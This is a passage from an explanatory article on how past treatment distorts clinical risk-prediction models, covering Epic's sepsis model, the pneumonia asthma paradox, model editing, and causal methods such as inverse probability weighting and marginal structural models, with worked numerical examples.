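According to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review, Epic responded that other organisations had studied the same model with different workflows and published evidence that it improved patients' outcomes. Such evidence could outweigh a poor AUC, since an alert might still speed up treatment that a busy doctor had started to consider. But it would not show that the model detects sepsis before doctors do.

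Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) describes it as a set of decision trees that each hospital trains on its own records. The label is now Sepsis-3, a standard clinical definition, instead of the time a clinician intervened. But the features still include medications and procedures, so the model's predictions can depend on whether doctors already suspect sepsis.

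The new version's test results look much better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) covered 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92, though many alerts were false. Epic may still not have fixed the leakage, because the first version also reached 0.87 when predictions made after treatment were counted. For a fair comparison with the first version's 0.47, the new version would have to be tested with the same early cut-off.

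Even the better label may come too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read summaries of eight real sepsis cases. On average, they recommended starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. Clinicians may suspect sepsis sooner when reading a case for a survey than they would on a busy ward. Still, when a model predicts Sepsis-3 six hours ahead, doctors may often suspect sepsis already.

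### Does a model have to be readable?

Caruana and colleagues defend the pneumonia project's decision to shelve its neural network, arguing that experts can search a readable model for errors that nobody has thought of. Santos-Rodriguez, Sokol and colleagues describe a 2025 seminar on medical AI where Caruana still argued for such models in a keynote.

Critics of this position reply that medical theory is often too weak for experts to tell a good pattern from a bad one. Doctors used aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. Surgeons long removed as much breast tissue as they could from cancer patients because their theory of the disease implied that this would prevent recurrence, and trials later proved the theory wrong. An expert with a mistaken theory might "correct" a curve that was right. The critics argue that the pneumonia model accurately described deaths under the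 care of the time, and that the mistake was planning to use it for a different decision. They would allow any model, readable or not, for the specific uses in which it has passed empirical tests, including trials that measure patients' outcomes. They also warn that choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to read could lead to deaths.

Critics are right that a plausible curve proves little, but whether the testing they recommend would catch an error depends on which test a hospital runs. A model with the asthma error would have passed the usual test on held-out patients. A trial could have exposed the error, though perhaps only after doctors had sent patients with asthma home. Reviewing the curves first takes little effort and puts no patient at risk.

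Readable models may also lose less accuracy than critics fear, at least for data in tables. On the readmission data, the additive model had an AUC of 0.7833, and the best of the less readable models had 0.7835. Scans and X-rays are harder because a single pixel has no medical meaning, so a doctor would learn nothing from a curve for each one.

Carriero and colleagues warn that explanations of a model trained on correlations describe patterns in its data, which may not reflect causes. This applies both to readable models and to software that tries to explain unreadable ones. In their simulation, an insulin prescription was the strongest predictor of kidney disease, but only because it identified people with diabetes and the model had no other data on who had the condition. A doctor who took the explanation as advice might stop a patient's insulin. Carriero and colleagues conclude that such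 explanations are a poor way to judge whether a model makes medical sense.

Caruana and colleagues accept much of this. They say their curves show correlations and would change if someone added or removed features, and they use the curves to raise questions for further study. The objections are weaker against this more modest use than against certifying a model as safe.

Epic's first sepsis model shows why both approaches are needed. It was a logistic regression, one of the easiest kinds of model to read, but it was proprietary. A doctor who could see its weights might have become suspicious if treatment orders had large ones. Kamran and colleagues had to test the model to learn how well it worked before those orders were placed.

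## Changing the label or editing the model

To remove the distortion, the developer has to change the model, the label or the choice of training patients. A hospital can't remove it by improving its care. Tal points out that labels often fail to match the target because doctors treated patients correctly and responsibly.

Caruana and colleagues mention three ways the team could have repaired the pneumonia project's neural network: removing the asthma feature, retraining the network without asthma patients, or changing those patients' labels to 1, as if they had all died. Developers can also edit a readable model by hand, leave out every patient who received the treatment, or give the model the treatment as an input. Each of these repairs is quick to try but can leave high-risk patients looking safe or make low-risk patients look dangerous.

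### Deleting the feature

In the invented hospital, a model without the asthma feature predicts the average recorded risk, 10.3%, for everyone. That is just above the 10% threshold for admission, but less than half the untreated risk of patients with asthma. Retraining without the asthma patients changes little, since the model then predicts 10.6% for them, as for everyone else.

Real records contain other clues to who has asthma. Suppose the invented hospital also records inhaler use, and that 90% of patients with asthma use an inhaler, compared with 5% of the others. Suppose too that inhaler use is related to death only through asthma. A model retrained on inhaler use alone predicts a risk of 8.8% for patients who use an inhaler and 10.6% for those who don't. The hospital would still send home 900 of its 1,000 patients with asthma, even though the model has no asthma feature.

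Caruana says removing the variables for asthma, chest pain and heart disease can't solve the problem. The 1997 pneumonia variables also included wheezing and the number of other illnesses, and both could act as proxies for asthma.

*Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (2019) measured how much the remaining features in intensive care records can reveal about a treatment. Clinicians' and a model's assessments differed on a measure of how well the lungs move oxygen into the blood. Among patients with good readings, the death rate was 4.6% for those without a breathing tube and 13% for those with one, and the model had learned a blend of the two rates. Using the other features, the researchers predicted with 97% accuracy which patients had a tube, so leaving the tube out of such a model would hide very little.

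A more thorough approach is to adjust all the features until they contain no statistical information about the unwanted one. *Removing the influence of a group variable in high-dimensional predictive modelling* (2018) describes such a method. In the invented hospital, it would stop inhaler use from revealing which patients have asthma. But the model would then have no way to distinguish those patients from the rest, so its prediction would return to 10.3%, which still wouldn't reflect asthma's true effect on risk.

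### Editing a weight or a curve

Caruana recommends keeping the suspect features in a readable model and editing what it learned about them. If the model includes asthma, much of the misleading pattern is in the asthma term, where a developer can find it. Setting that term to zero doesn't change the rest of the model. If the developer deletes the feature and retrains, the curves for related features will change and may pick up the misleading pattern.

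Choosing the new weight is difficult. A logistic regression fitted to the invented hospital's records gives asthma a weight of −0.32 on the log-odds scale. Setting this to zero gives patients with asthma a predicted risk of 10.6%, the same as everyone else. The weight would have to be +0.89 to reproduce the true difference between the groups. Even then, the predicted risk for patients with asthma would be too low, at 22.5%, because past care also lowered the recorded risk of the other patients, and with it the model's baseline.

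Nobody could calculate the weight of +0.89 from the records, because that requires both groups' untreated risks, but assuming how well admission works gives a range. If admission cuts the risk of death by 30% in both groups, the weight should be −0.05. A 50% cut gives +0.23, and a 70% cut gives +0.66. A doctor who knows that asthma is dangerous can tell that the weight should be positive, but probably not how large it should be.

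*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes GAM Changer, software that lets doctors make such edits without writing code. It displays each curve of an additive model in a web browser. A doctor can select part of a curve and drag it, flatten it, join two points with a straight line or force it to rise steadily. The software records every edit with a note of the reason, and can undo it. It also shows which other characteristics are common among the affected patients, so a doctor changing the curve for old age might notice that the edit mostly affects women.

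A doctor on the team trained a sepsis model on about four-fifths of a dataset of 26,564 children, kept the rest for testing, and edited the model with GAM Changer. Predicted risk dipped for children with temperatures between 103°F and 104°F, perhaps because doctors were waiting to see whether drugs would bring the fever down before they treated for sepsis. The doctor flattened the dip so that the model would not underestimate these children's risk. The doctor also removed a peak at 96°F, which had no physiological explanation, and several small dips above 104°F.

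These edits are easier to defend than a new asthma weight because the neighbouring parts of the curve suggest what the value should be, whereas a yes-or-no feature such as asthma has no neighbouring values. But the edits don't fix the larger problem, which is that the model's label was whether a child received treatment for sepsis. Even with a perfectly smooth curve, the model would still predict what doctors did.

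GAM Changer recalculates the model's accuracy after each edit, which helps doctors notice accidental damage. But it measures accuracy against the recorded labels. In the earlier test on invented patients, ranking asthma correctly lowered the AUC from 0.54 to 0.46, so a doctor who trusted the AUC would undo the correct edit.

### Counting treatment as a bad outcome

Changing the label to 1 for every patient with asthma would teach the model that asthma is always fatal. Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that this conflates receiving care with dying. A milder version records a bad outcome if the patient died or received intensive care, so a patient whom intensive care saved no longer has the same label as one who was never in danger.

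Suppose the treatment in the invented hospital is intensive care instead of ordinary admission, with the same figures as before. If doctors treat a share $e$ of a group, and the others die at the untreated rate $r_0$, the new label equals 1 for a share

$$e + (1-e)\,r_0$$

The table adds a third group, whom doctors often send to intensive care as a precaution although it does nothing for them.

| | Asthma | No asthma | Treated without need |
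|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated risk | 25% | 12% | 2% |
| Share sent to intensive care | 90% | 20% | 60% |
| Recorded deaths | 7.9% | 10.6% | 2.0% |
| Death or intensive care | 92.5% | 29.6% | 60.8% |

The combined label puts asthma back above the other pneumonia patients. But it also gives the third group twice the score of patients who are six times as likely to die without treatment. The label largely reflects whom doctors used to send to intensive care, so a hospital that follows the model will tend to repeat those decisions, including the unnecessary admissions. The model will also underrate patients whom doctors used to neglect. If only 10% of a group with an untreated risk of 25% had gone to intensive care, its score would be 32.5%, about a third of the score for asthma.

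Together, the two labels put bounds on the untreated risk. The combined label's rate can't be lower than the untreated risk, because it counts every treated patient as a failure, and at worst they would all have died without treatment. The recorded death rate can't be higher than the untreated risk, as long as the treatment does no harm. The untreated risk must therefore lie between 7.9% and 92.5% for patients with asthma, and between 10.6% and 29.6% for those without. These ranges hold however doctors chose whom to treat, but they overlap, so the records alone can't show which group has the higher untreated risk.

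Hospital early-warning scores, which alert staff to inpatients who are getting worse, often use a similar label, such as death or transfer to intensive care within the next day. A hospital with spare intensive care beds may transfer patients whom another hospital would treat on the ward, and its records will then show more deterioration even if its patients are no sicker.

### The pneumonia project's "dire outcome"

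The pneumonia project itself used a combined label for its second dataset. In their 2005 study, Cooper and colleagues predicted a "dire outcome", which meant any of the following:

- death within 30 days;
- a first admission to intensive care because of respiratory failure, shock, or cardiac or respiratory arrest;
- a severe complication, such as a heart attack, a stroke or kidney failure that required dialysis.

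The 2,287 patients came from five medical institutions in Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax, Nova Scotia, between 1991 and 1994, and some were treated at home. The researchers trained 11 models using facts that doctors often have just before deciding where to treat a patient.

Of the 686 test patients, 79 had a dire outcome, but only 34 of these died. Another 27 counted solely because they went to intensive care. Cooper and colleagues concluded that death was a poor substitute for the broader outcome. They chose the broader label because doctors deciding where to treat someone probably worry about serious complications as well as death. They didn't present this label as a correction for the effect of treatment or discuss the asthma problem in the paper.

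The label corrects some of that effect. It records a bad outcome for a patient who stopped breathing and survived in intensive care, but a good one for a patient whom doctors sent there as a precaution and who never got worse. If doctors admitted most asthma patients to intensive care early and prevented their decline, the dire-outcome label would still make them look safe. Restricting which intensive care admissions count as bad outcomes avoids penalising precaution, but it misses the cases in which precaution worked.

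The most accurate network also learned from treatment less directly. It was trained to predict dire outcomes along with facts about each patient's care, including length of stay, hospital costs and whether the patient received intensive care. The researchers reasoned that a long stay can show that a survivor had been seriously ill. This network had an AUC of 0.863, compared with 0.854 for an ordinary one. It also used a different method for ranking patients, so the small gain can't be attributed to the extra predictions alone.

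Cooper and colleagues then examined what would happen if doctors followed the network's advice, using a threshold low enough to send home only low-risk patients.

| | Doctors' decisions | Network's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Patients treated at home | 280 | 394 |
| Dire outcomes among them | 5 (1.8%) | 5 (1.3%) |
| Patients admitted | 406 | 292 |

The researchers estimated that a similar drop in admissions across American emergency departments would save about $1.5 billion a year in 1994 dollars. The estimate assumes that patients would have had the same outcomes at home as in hospital. Of the 394 patients the network would have sent home, 132 had actually stayed in hospital. The paper's figures imply that three of its five dire outcomes occurred among those 132. Nobody knows how many of them would have had dire outcomes at home. So even with the broader label, the project still relied on much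 the same assumption as in 1997.

### Dropping treated patients

One way to keep treatment from making high-risk patients look safe is to train the model only on untreated patients. This works with data from a trial that randomly assigned patients to treatment or no treatment, but it can fail badly with ordinary records.

Suppose 500 of the invented hospital's 1,000 asthma patients are mild cases with an untreated risk of 10%, and the other 500 are severe cases with an untreated risk of 40%. The group's average is still 25%. Doctors again admit 900, but now they choose carefully, so the 100 patients who go home are all mild cases, and ten of them die. A developer who drops the admitted patients will estimate the untreated risk at 10%.

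If 6% of the admitted patients still die, the recorded risk for the whole asthma group is 6.4%. Dropping the treated patients raises the estimate, but closes only about a fifth of the gap between 6.4% and 25%. If doctors chose at random which patients without asthma to admit, the estimate for those patients will be a correct 12%, and the model will still rank patients with asthma as safer.

If severity were recorded, the model could learn that mild patients have a 10% risk at home, but it still couldn't learn the risk for severe patients at home, because the data would include none. This violates positivity, the condition that every kind of patient has some chance of receiving each treatment being compared. The 1997 pneumonia database held only inpatients, so dropping the admitted patients would leave no data.

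### Adding treatment as a feature

A developer can keep everyone in the data and tell the model who received the treatment. In a logistic regression with treatment $T$ and features $X_1$ and $X_2$, this means fitting

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 T + \beta_2 X_1 + \beta_3 X_2$$

To estimate a new patient's untreated risk, the doctor sets $T$ to 0. The model can learn about the other features from all the patients, and $\beta_1$ accounts for the treatment's effect.

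This version of the model assumes that treatment multiplies everyone's odds by the same amount. The assumption lets it predict the risk for severe patients at home even if the data include none, but the records can't show whether the prediction is right. The model also requires data on how ill the patients were. If the hospital didn't record severity, and the model lets the effect of admission differ between patients with and without asthma, it will again predict 10% for an asthma patient at home, because its only data on such patients come from the same 100 mild cases.

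*Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) warns that adding features may not be enough when treatment can affect them. If doctors measure a patient's blood oxygen after oxygen therapy has raised it, for example, the better reading will account for part of the therapy's benefit in the model, which will then underestimate the therapy's effect.

Groenwold, Moons and colleagues (2016) compared these approaches in *Explicit inclusion of treatment in prognostic modelling was recommended*, using simulated patients whose true untreated risks they knew. Each dataset had 1,000 patients and two predictors of a bad outcome. About half the patients received a treatment that halved their odds of that outcome. In some datasets treatment was random, as in a trial, and in others sicker patients received it more often, as in routine care. They created 1,000 datasets for each situation.

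The correct decision was to treat anyone whose untreated risk exceeded 10%. The table gives the share of those patients whom each model missed.

| Data used to build the model | Ignore treatment | Drop treated patients | Add treatment as a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial, both predictors recorded | 20.8% | 6.6% | 5.8% |
| Routine care, both predictors recorded | 24.9% | 12.4% | 6.3% |
| Routine care, one predictor unrecorded | 35.1% | 50.0% | 40.9% |
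| Routine care, unrecorded predictor twice as strong | 37.7% | 84.3% | 73.1% |

When the data included both predictors, adding treatment to the model was clearly the best choice. In routine care it cut missed treatments by about three-quarters, but the AUC rose only from 0.789 to 0.799, so a developer who looked only at AUC might have rejected the change. When the treatment was weak, lowering the odds by only a tenth, ignoring it did almost no harm.

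The ranking changes when a predictor is missing. Among patients who look the same on paper, doctors have treated the sicker ones, so the treated patients do worse, and the untreated ones better, than they would if the two groups were equally sick. The model therefore underestimates the risk of going without treatment. Statisticians call this unmeasured confounding, where unrecorded differences between patients affect both who gets treated and who does badly. With the strong predictor missing, adding treatment to the model produced about twice as many missed treatments as ignoring it.

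In that situation, though, the model that ignored treatment recommended treating 33% of the patients who didn't need it, compared with 10% for the model that included treatment. Groenwold and colleagues recommend including treatment, but say that when a predictor may be missing, the choice should depend on which errors matter most. In decisions about sending pneumonia patients home, a missed treatment is usually the worse error.

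The simulated conditions also favored the method. The fitted equation had the same form as the one that generated the outcomes, treatment worked equally well for everyone, and no patients started or stopped treatment later. The good results when both predictors were recorded are therefore close to the best a developer could expect.

### Testing a repaired model on treated patients

A successfully repaired model can look inaccurate when a hospital tests it. If the model correctly predicts patients' risk without treatment, but the patients in the test received effective treatment, fewer of them will die than the model predicted.

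Pajouheshnia, Peelen and colleagues simulated this problem in *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model* (2017). They built models on untreated patients, then tested them on new groups of 1,000 patients, some of whom had been treated. In the situations below, half the patients received a treatment that halved the odds of the outcome. The table gives the number of observed outcomes divided by the number predicted. A correct model should score 1, and a score below 1 makes it appear to overestimate risk. The last column uses weighting, which gives more influence to untreated patients who resemble the treated ones.

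| Who received treatment | Keep everyone | Drop treated patients | Weight, then drop treated patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients chosen at random | 0.79 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Higher-risk patients more often | 0.76 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Nearly everyone above an 18% risk | 0.72 | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| Higher-risk patients, with a strong predictor unrecorded | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

Dropping the treated patients appears to work in the first three situations, but in the third, so few high-risk patients remain in the test that we learn little from a score of 1.01 about predictions for the patients who matter most. Weighting is also unreliable in the third situation. Its average score is close to 1, but scores vary widely between tests because a few unusual patients have very large weights.

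When a strong predictor was missing, both repairs made the test more misleading than keeping all the patients in it. The untreated patients were mostly those at low risk according to the missing predictor, so a good model appeared to overpredict bad outcomes by a factor of two and a half.

A hospital that sees fewer deaths than predicted can recalibrate the model by lowering all its predictions until their average matches the observed death rate. Pajouheshnia and colleagues advise against this when the purpose is to test the original model. If treatment caused the gap, recalibration would also move the predictions back towards risk under past care, undoing the repair.

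To choose among these methods, a hospital must know who received treatment and why. Pajouheshnia and colleagues cite a systematic review of heart-risk models that found very few validation studies reported treatment during follow-up.

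## Estimating risk under a stated treatment

Dropping treated patients, or adding treatment as a feature, can fail when doctors chose whom to treat for reasons missing from the records, or when they treated every patient of a given kind. Prediction under intervention means estimating a patient's risk under a treatment plan stated in advance, such as "goes home with antibiotics and stays out of hospital for 30 days". This method doesn't remove either problem, but it requires developers to check for both before trusting an estimate. It has five steps.

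1. State the treatment plan, the moment of prediction and the outcome.
2. List everything that leads doctors to give the treatment, and mark whatever also affects the outcome.
3. Check that the records meet three conditions: no unmeasured confounding, positivity and a well-defined treatment.
4. Estimate the risk.
5. Vary the assumptions and see how far the estimate moves.

### Choosing the question

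In their 2020 paper, van Geloven and colleagues argue that developers should decide which risk they want to estimate before they choose a method, because each common way of handling later treatment estimates a different risk. Their example uses 2,045 Dutch patients who started dialysis, which does the work of failed kidneys. Over the following years, 749 of them received a kidney transplant and 1,470 died, 248 of these after a transplant. The table shows four ten-year figures for a 50-year-old starting haemodialysis, the kind that filters blood through a machine.

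| Question | In symbols | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is death if transplants continue as before? | $P(t_{\text{death}} \le 10 \mid X)$ | 43% |
| How likely is death or a transplant, whichever comes first? | $P(\min(t_{\text{death}}, t_{\text{transplant}}) \le 10 \mid X)$ | 95% |
| How likely is death before any transplant? | $P(t_{\text{death}} \le 10,\ t_{\text{death}} < t_{\text{transplant}} \mid X)$ | 34% |
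| How likely is death if nobody receives a transplant? | $P(t_{\text{death}}^{\text{no transplant}} \le 10 \mid X)$ | 59–62% |

Each figure has a use. A patient on the waiting list might ask about the 34%, and a planner who needs to know how many people will still be on dialysis in ten years can subtract the 95% from 100%. But for deciding whether to offer a transplant, van Geloven and colleagues recommend the untreated risk in the last row. The other three figures are accurate only while hospitals allocate transplants as they did before, and a hospital that used these figures to decide who gets a transplant would change that allocation.

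Some statisticians object to estimating risks in a world without transplants, because nobody can observe that world. Van Geloven and colleagues reply that a model's intended use should determine which risk it estimates, and that developers can report how much the estimate depends on doubtful assumptions. They add that the other three figures also depend on a strong assumption, that treatment habits will stay the same, which nobody can test in advance. The objection still has some force, because a hospital can later check whether its treatment habits changed but can't check what would have happened without transplants.

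Developers often don't state which treatment their risk estimates assume. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 16 models that predicted death on dialysis. For five models, the developers stopped following patients at transplant, which amounts to estimating risk without a transplant, but they didn't explain this. For three they counted deaths after transplant, for three they excluded transplanted patients, and for five they didn't report what they had done.

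Not every risk prediction needs to specify a treatment. Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, object to a claim that any non-causal prediction model may be futile or even harmful. They point out that clinical prediction models aim to estimate the probability of an outcome, not to establish what changing a risk factor would do. That is a fair defence of a model used to tell patients what to expect or to plan a service, but it doesn't cover a model whose score is used to decide who gets the treatment.

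### What the records must contain

Here, $L$ denotes the recorded facts that influenced past treatment, such as how ill each patient was, and $X$ still denotes the features the finished model will use. The two can overlap. To estimate untreated risk, a developer needs three conditions to hold.

No unmeasured confounding means that, among patients with the same $X$ and $L$, those who received the treatment would have died without it as often as those who actually went without:

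$$P(Y(0)=1 \mid X, L, T=1) = P(Y(0)=1 \mid X, L, T=0)$$

No test on the records can confirm this, because the left-hand side describes something that never happened. Van Geloven and colleagues say developers have to ask the people who made the treatment decisions. For example, a doctor might mention that she admits patients who live alone, and the developer can then check whether the records show who lives alone.

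A developer should adjust for the causes of treatment, not its consequences, so adding every available variable to $L$ isn't safe. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of Covid-19 deaths, fitted to the records of more than 17 million British adults, in which current smokers appeared to be at lower risk. The model also included lung disease, which smoking causes, so it probably attributed part of smoking's harm to the disease. Its developers warned against reading the result as cause and effect, but some policymakers did, and France nearly left smokers out of its shielding policy.

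For untreated risk, positivity requires only that every kind of patient had some chance of not being treated: $P(T=0 \mid X, L) > 0$. Developers often break this condition. The 2024 paper cites a review of 58 studies of models for patients on ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. Every study used only patients who had received ECMO, yet 11 had the stated main aim of helping doctors decide whether to start it.

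The treatment must also be well defined, so that the outcomes of untreated patients in the records apply to the plan the doctor is considering. "Treated at home" could mean daily nurse visits or no care at all. In the prostate cancer study by Zugna and colleagues, the 408 men counted as untreated were those who didn't have surgery within six months. Some had radiotherapy or hormone therapy, and others were only monitored. The study's "no surgery" risk describes that mixture, so it would not suit a man considering refusing all treatment.

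### Weighting a small cohort by hand

In the earlier example, the invented hospital had 1,000 asthma patients. Half were mild cases with an untreated risk of 10% and half were severe cases with an untreated risk of 40%, so the average untreated risk was 25%. The records couldn't provide that figure when doctors sent home only mild cases. In a second version of the example, doctors also sent home 25 severe patients, and 10 of them died.

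| | Mild | Severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Sent home (untreated) | 100 | 25 | 125 |
| Deaths among those sent home | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Chance of being sent home | 20% | 5% | |
| Weight | 5 | 20 | |
| Weighted patients | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Weighted deaths | 50 | 200 | 250 |

The raw death rate among untreated patients is 20 out of 125, or 16%. It is too low because four-fifths of the patients who went home were mild cases, compared with half of the whole group.

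Inverse probability weighting corrects the mix. Each untreated patient gets a weight equal to one divided by the chance that such a patient went untreated:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{P(T=0 \mid X_i, L_i)} \qquad\qquad \hat{r}_0 = \frac{\sum_{i:\,T_i=0} w_i Y_i}{\sum_{i:\,T_i=0} w_i}$$

One in five mild patients went home, so each mild patient who went home counts as five. One in 20 severe patients went home, so each of those counts as 20. The weighted group has the same mix of mild and severe patients as the original 1,000, and its death rate is 25%.

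Outcome modelling reaches the same figure by another route. The developer estimates the death rate among untreated patients separately for each level of severity, applies those rates to everyone, including the patients who were admitted, and averages:

$$P(Y(0)=1 \mid X) = \sum_{\ell} P(L=\ell \mid X)\, P(Y=1 \mid T=0, X, L=\ell)$$

In this example, the risk if no one is admitted is $0.5 \times 10\% + 0.5 \times 40\% = 25\%$. Setting treatment to 1 instead of 0 in the same calculation gives the risk if everyone is admitted.

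The methods agree exactly here because severity is the only feature that matters and it has only two levels. With dozens of features, weighting requires a good model of who gets treated, and outcome modelling requires a good model of who dies. If the two methods' estimates differ greatly, at least one of the models is probably wrong.

If the doctor will know how severe the illness is when using the score, the model should include severity and report 10% or 40%. The 25% is for a score used when severity is unknown, perhaps by a nurse before any tests.

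### How far to trust the 25%

The estimate is much less certain than a cohort of 1,000 suggests, because everything known about severe patients at home comes from 25 people. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{0.5^2 \times \frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{100} + 0.5^2 \times \frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{25}} \approx 0.051$$

This gives a 95% range of roughly 15% to 35%. One more death among the severe patients at home would raise the estimate by two percentage points, but one more among the mild patients would raise it by only half a point.

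Statisticians often summarise the precision lost to uneven weights with an effective sample size, which is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is $1{,}000^2 / (100 \times 5^2 + 25 \times 20^2) = 80$, so the 125 untreated patients provide about as much information as 80 equally weighted ones.

If no severe patient had gone home, the weight for severe patients would be 500 divided by zero. A computer program might not report an error and could instead weight only the 100 mild patients and return 10%, the same wrong answer as dropping everyone who was admitted. The records would contain no information about severe patients at home. Their risk could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the group's average could be anything from 5% to 55%. An outcome model might still produce a single number by extending a pattern from milder patients, but that number would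 depend on the form of equation chosen.

The pneumonia project probably had this problem. If nearly all patients with asthma went to intensive care, as is usually reported, the project had few or no severe cases from which to estimate their risk without intensive care. A developer with this problem can look for a hospital that made different decisions, or limit the model to patients for whom doctors' decisions varied. For outcomes that take years to occur, van Geloven and colleagues suggest predicting over a shorter period that ends before all patients of a given kind have started treatment.

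A large cohort would narrow the 15% to 35% range but would not help with unmeasured confounding. Suppose doctors admitted the patients who looked worst, but the records describe patients only as "mild" or "severe". If the admitted patients had been sent home, more of them would have died than their recorded severity suggests. The developer can't measure this difference but can try several values for it.

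| Risk of admitted patients if sent home, relative to patients of the same recorded severity who went home | Untreated risk of the whole group |
|---|---|
| A quarter lower | 19.3% |
| The same | 25.0% |
| A quarter higher | 30.8% |
| Half as high again | 36.5% |

Doctors rarely send home the patients who worry them most, so the lower rows are more plausible than the top one. A hospital with a 10% threshold for admission would make the same decision in every row. With a 30% threshold, the decision would depend on the row, so the hospital would need to find out more about how its doctors choose whom to send home.

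### Treatment that starts or stops later

Admission is a single decision, but a person might start a statin at any time in ten years. High cholesterol at a later check-up makes a prescription more likely and also raises the risk of a heart attack, so the developer has to adjust for it. But statins work partly by lowering cholesterol, so adjusting for later cholesterol in the ordinary way would hide some of the drug's benefit. A doctor also couldn't use the resulting model to make a prediction today, because it would need next year's test results.

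A marginal structural model avoids this by using the later measurements only to calculate weights. In their 2018 paper, Sperrin and colleagues set out the method for risk prediction. Let $A_k$ be a person's treatment in year $k$, $X_0$ the features known at the time of prediction, and $X_k$ the same features measured again in year $k$. Each person's weight is

$$sw = \prod_{k=0}^{K} \frac{P(A_k \mid A_0, \ldots, A_{k-1}, X_0)}{P(A_k \mid A_0, \ldots, A_{k-1}, X_0, \ldots, X_k)}$$

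where $A_k$ takes the value that person actually had. The denominator is the chance of that year's treatment given everything measured so far, and the numerator is the same chance given only the starting features and past treatment. Suppose a man stays off statins for two years. In the first year his chance of doing so was 0.9. At the second review his cholesterol has risen, so his chance of remaining off statins is only 0.5, compared with 0.8 for men with the same starting features. His weight is $(0.9 \times 0.8)/(0.9 \times 0.5) = 1.6$. He counts for more than one person because many men like him started statins.

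The developer then fits a weighted model that contains only the starting features and the treatment history:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_X X_0 + \sum_{k=0}^{K} \beta_{A_k} A_k$$

Setting every $A_k$ to 0 gives the risk if the person never starts treatment, and setting them all to 1 gives the risk on continuous treatment.

In the team's simulations of routine care, only the weighted model gave unbiased estimates of untreated risk. But the simulated doctors based their decisions entirely on recorded facts, which real doctors don't. In the statin records, the ordinary model underestimated the odds of the outcome by about 11% among people who never started statins, while the weighted model's average prediction for them was almost exactly right. This is weaker support for the weighted model than it seems, because a correct estimate of everyone's untreated risk should be slightly too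 high for people who stayed healthy enough to avoid statins.

A developer can also stop following patients when they begin treatment and give more weight to similar patients who remain untreated. This method needs no records from after treatment starts. *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* describes marginal structural models as the more flexible choice. Van Geloven and colleagues tried both approaches on the dialysis patients, with and without weights, and the four estimates range from 59% to 62%, as shown in the table above. Their close agreement is limited reassurance because all four rely on a short list of recorded facts. The weights used only other illnesses, body mass index and blood calcium. If surgeons choose healthier patients for transplants in ways these measures miss, the patients left on dialysis are sicker than average and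 all four estimates are too high.

### Borrowing the effect from a trial

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the treatment, so a developer can take the treatment's effect from a trial instead of estimating it from records in which doctors decided. Xu and colleagues did this when they assumed that statins cut cardiovascular risk by 25%. They split each person's follow-up at the first prescription and fixed the effect from that date:

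$$h(t \mid X) = h_0(t)\, \exp\big(\beta X + \log(0.75)\, A(t)\big)$$

Here $h$ is the rate of events at time $t$, and $A(t)$ switches from 0 to 1 when the person starts a statin. Fitting estimates $h_0$ and $\beta$ but keeps the 0.75 fixed. To predict untreated risk, the developer sets $A(t)$ to 0 throughout.

The rough formula from the earlier label check, $r_0 = m/(1 - ek)$, is a simple version of the same idea. In the invented hospital, admission cuts the risk of patients with asthma by 76%, from 25% to 6%. Doctors admitted 90% of them and 7.9% of the whole group died, so the formula gives $7.9\% / (1 - 0.9 \times 0.76) = 25\%$. The formula doesn't need a record of severity, but it assumes that admitted patients had the same untreated risk as those sent home. Suppose instead that doctors send home only the 100 mildest cases out of 1,000, ten of whom die, and admission cuts the risk of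 everyone else by 76%. Then 6.76% of the group die, and the formula gives only 21.4%. A developer who knows which patients were admitted can avoid this error by dividing only those patients' deaths by 0.24. The 57.6 expected deaths among them become 240, and the ten deaths at home bring the total to 250 out of 1,000, or 25%. Both calculations need a trustworthy estimate of the effect of admission, and the pneumonia researchers had no trial comparing home and hospital care to provide one.

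Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021), in *Invited Commentary*, call the method pragmatic and promising. Its weak point is that trial patients may be healthier than clinic patients or take their tablets more reliably.

The odds ratio for a whole trial can differ from the odds ratio for each kind of patient in it, even if the treatment works equally well for everyone. Suppose half the patients have an untreated risk of 20%, the other half have an untreated risk of 80%, and the treatment halves everyone's odds. The risks fall to 11.1% and 66.7%, so the average falls from 50% to 38.9%. The odds ratio calculated from those averages is 0.64, not 0.5. If a developer puts 0.64 into a model that already separates the two groups, the model will underestimate the treatment's effect. Hazard ratios, which compare rates of events over time, have a similar problem.

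### Four models tested on four million patients

A person with high blood pressure sees the doctor repeatedly and may try tablets to lower it, a statin or a diet. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, a 2026 study by Sperrin and others, compares ways to keep predictions of ten-year cardiovascular risk consistent from one visit to the next. It used the primary care records of two million women and two million men in the UK. The researchers fitted their models to half of the records and tested them on the rest.

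The example patient is Jane, an invented 65-year-old with type 2 diabetes and a systolic blood pressure of 140. An ordinary model puts her risk at 15.3% without blood-pressure drugs and 17.7% with them, which makes the drugs look harmful. Each of the four alternative models uses treatment effects from earlier research, mostly trials, to correct this.

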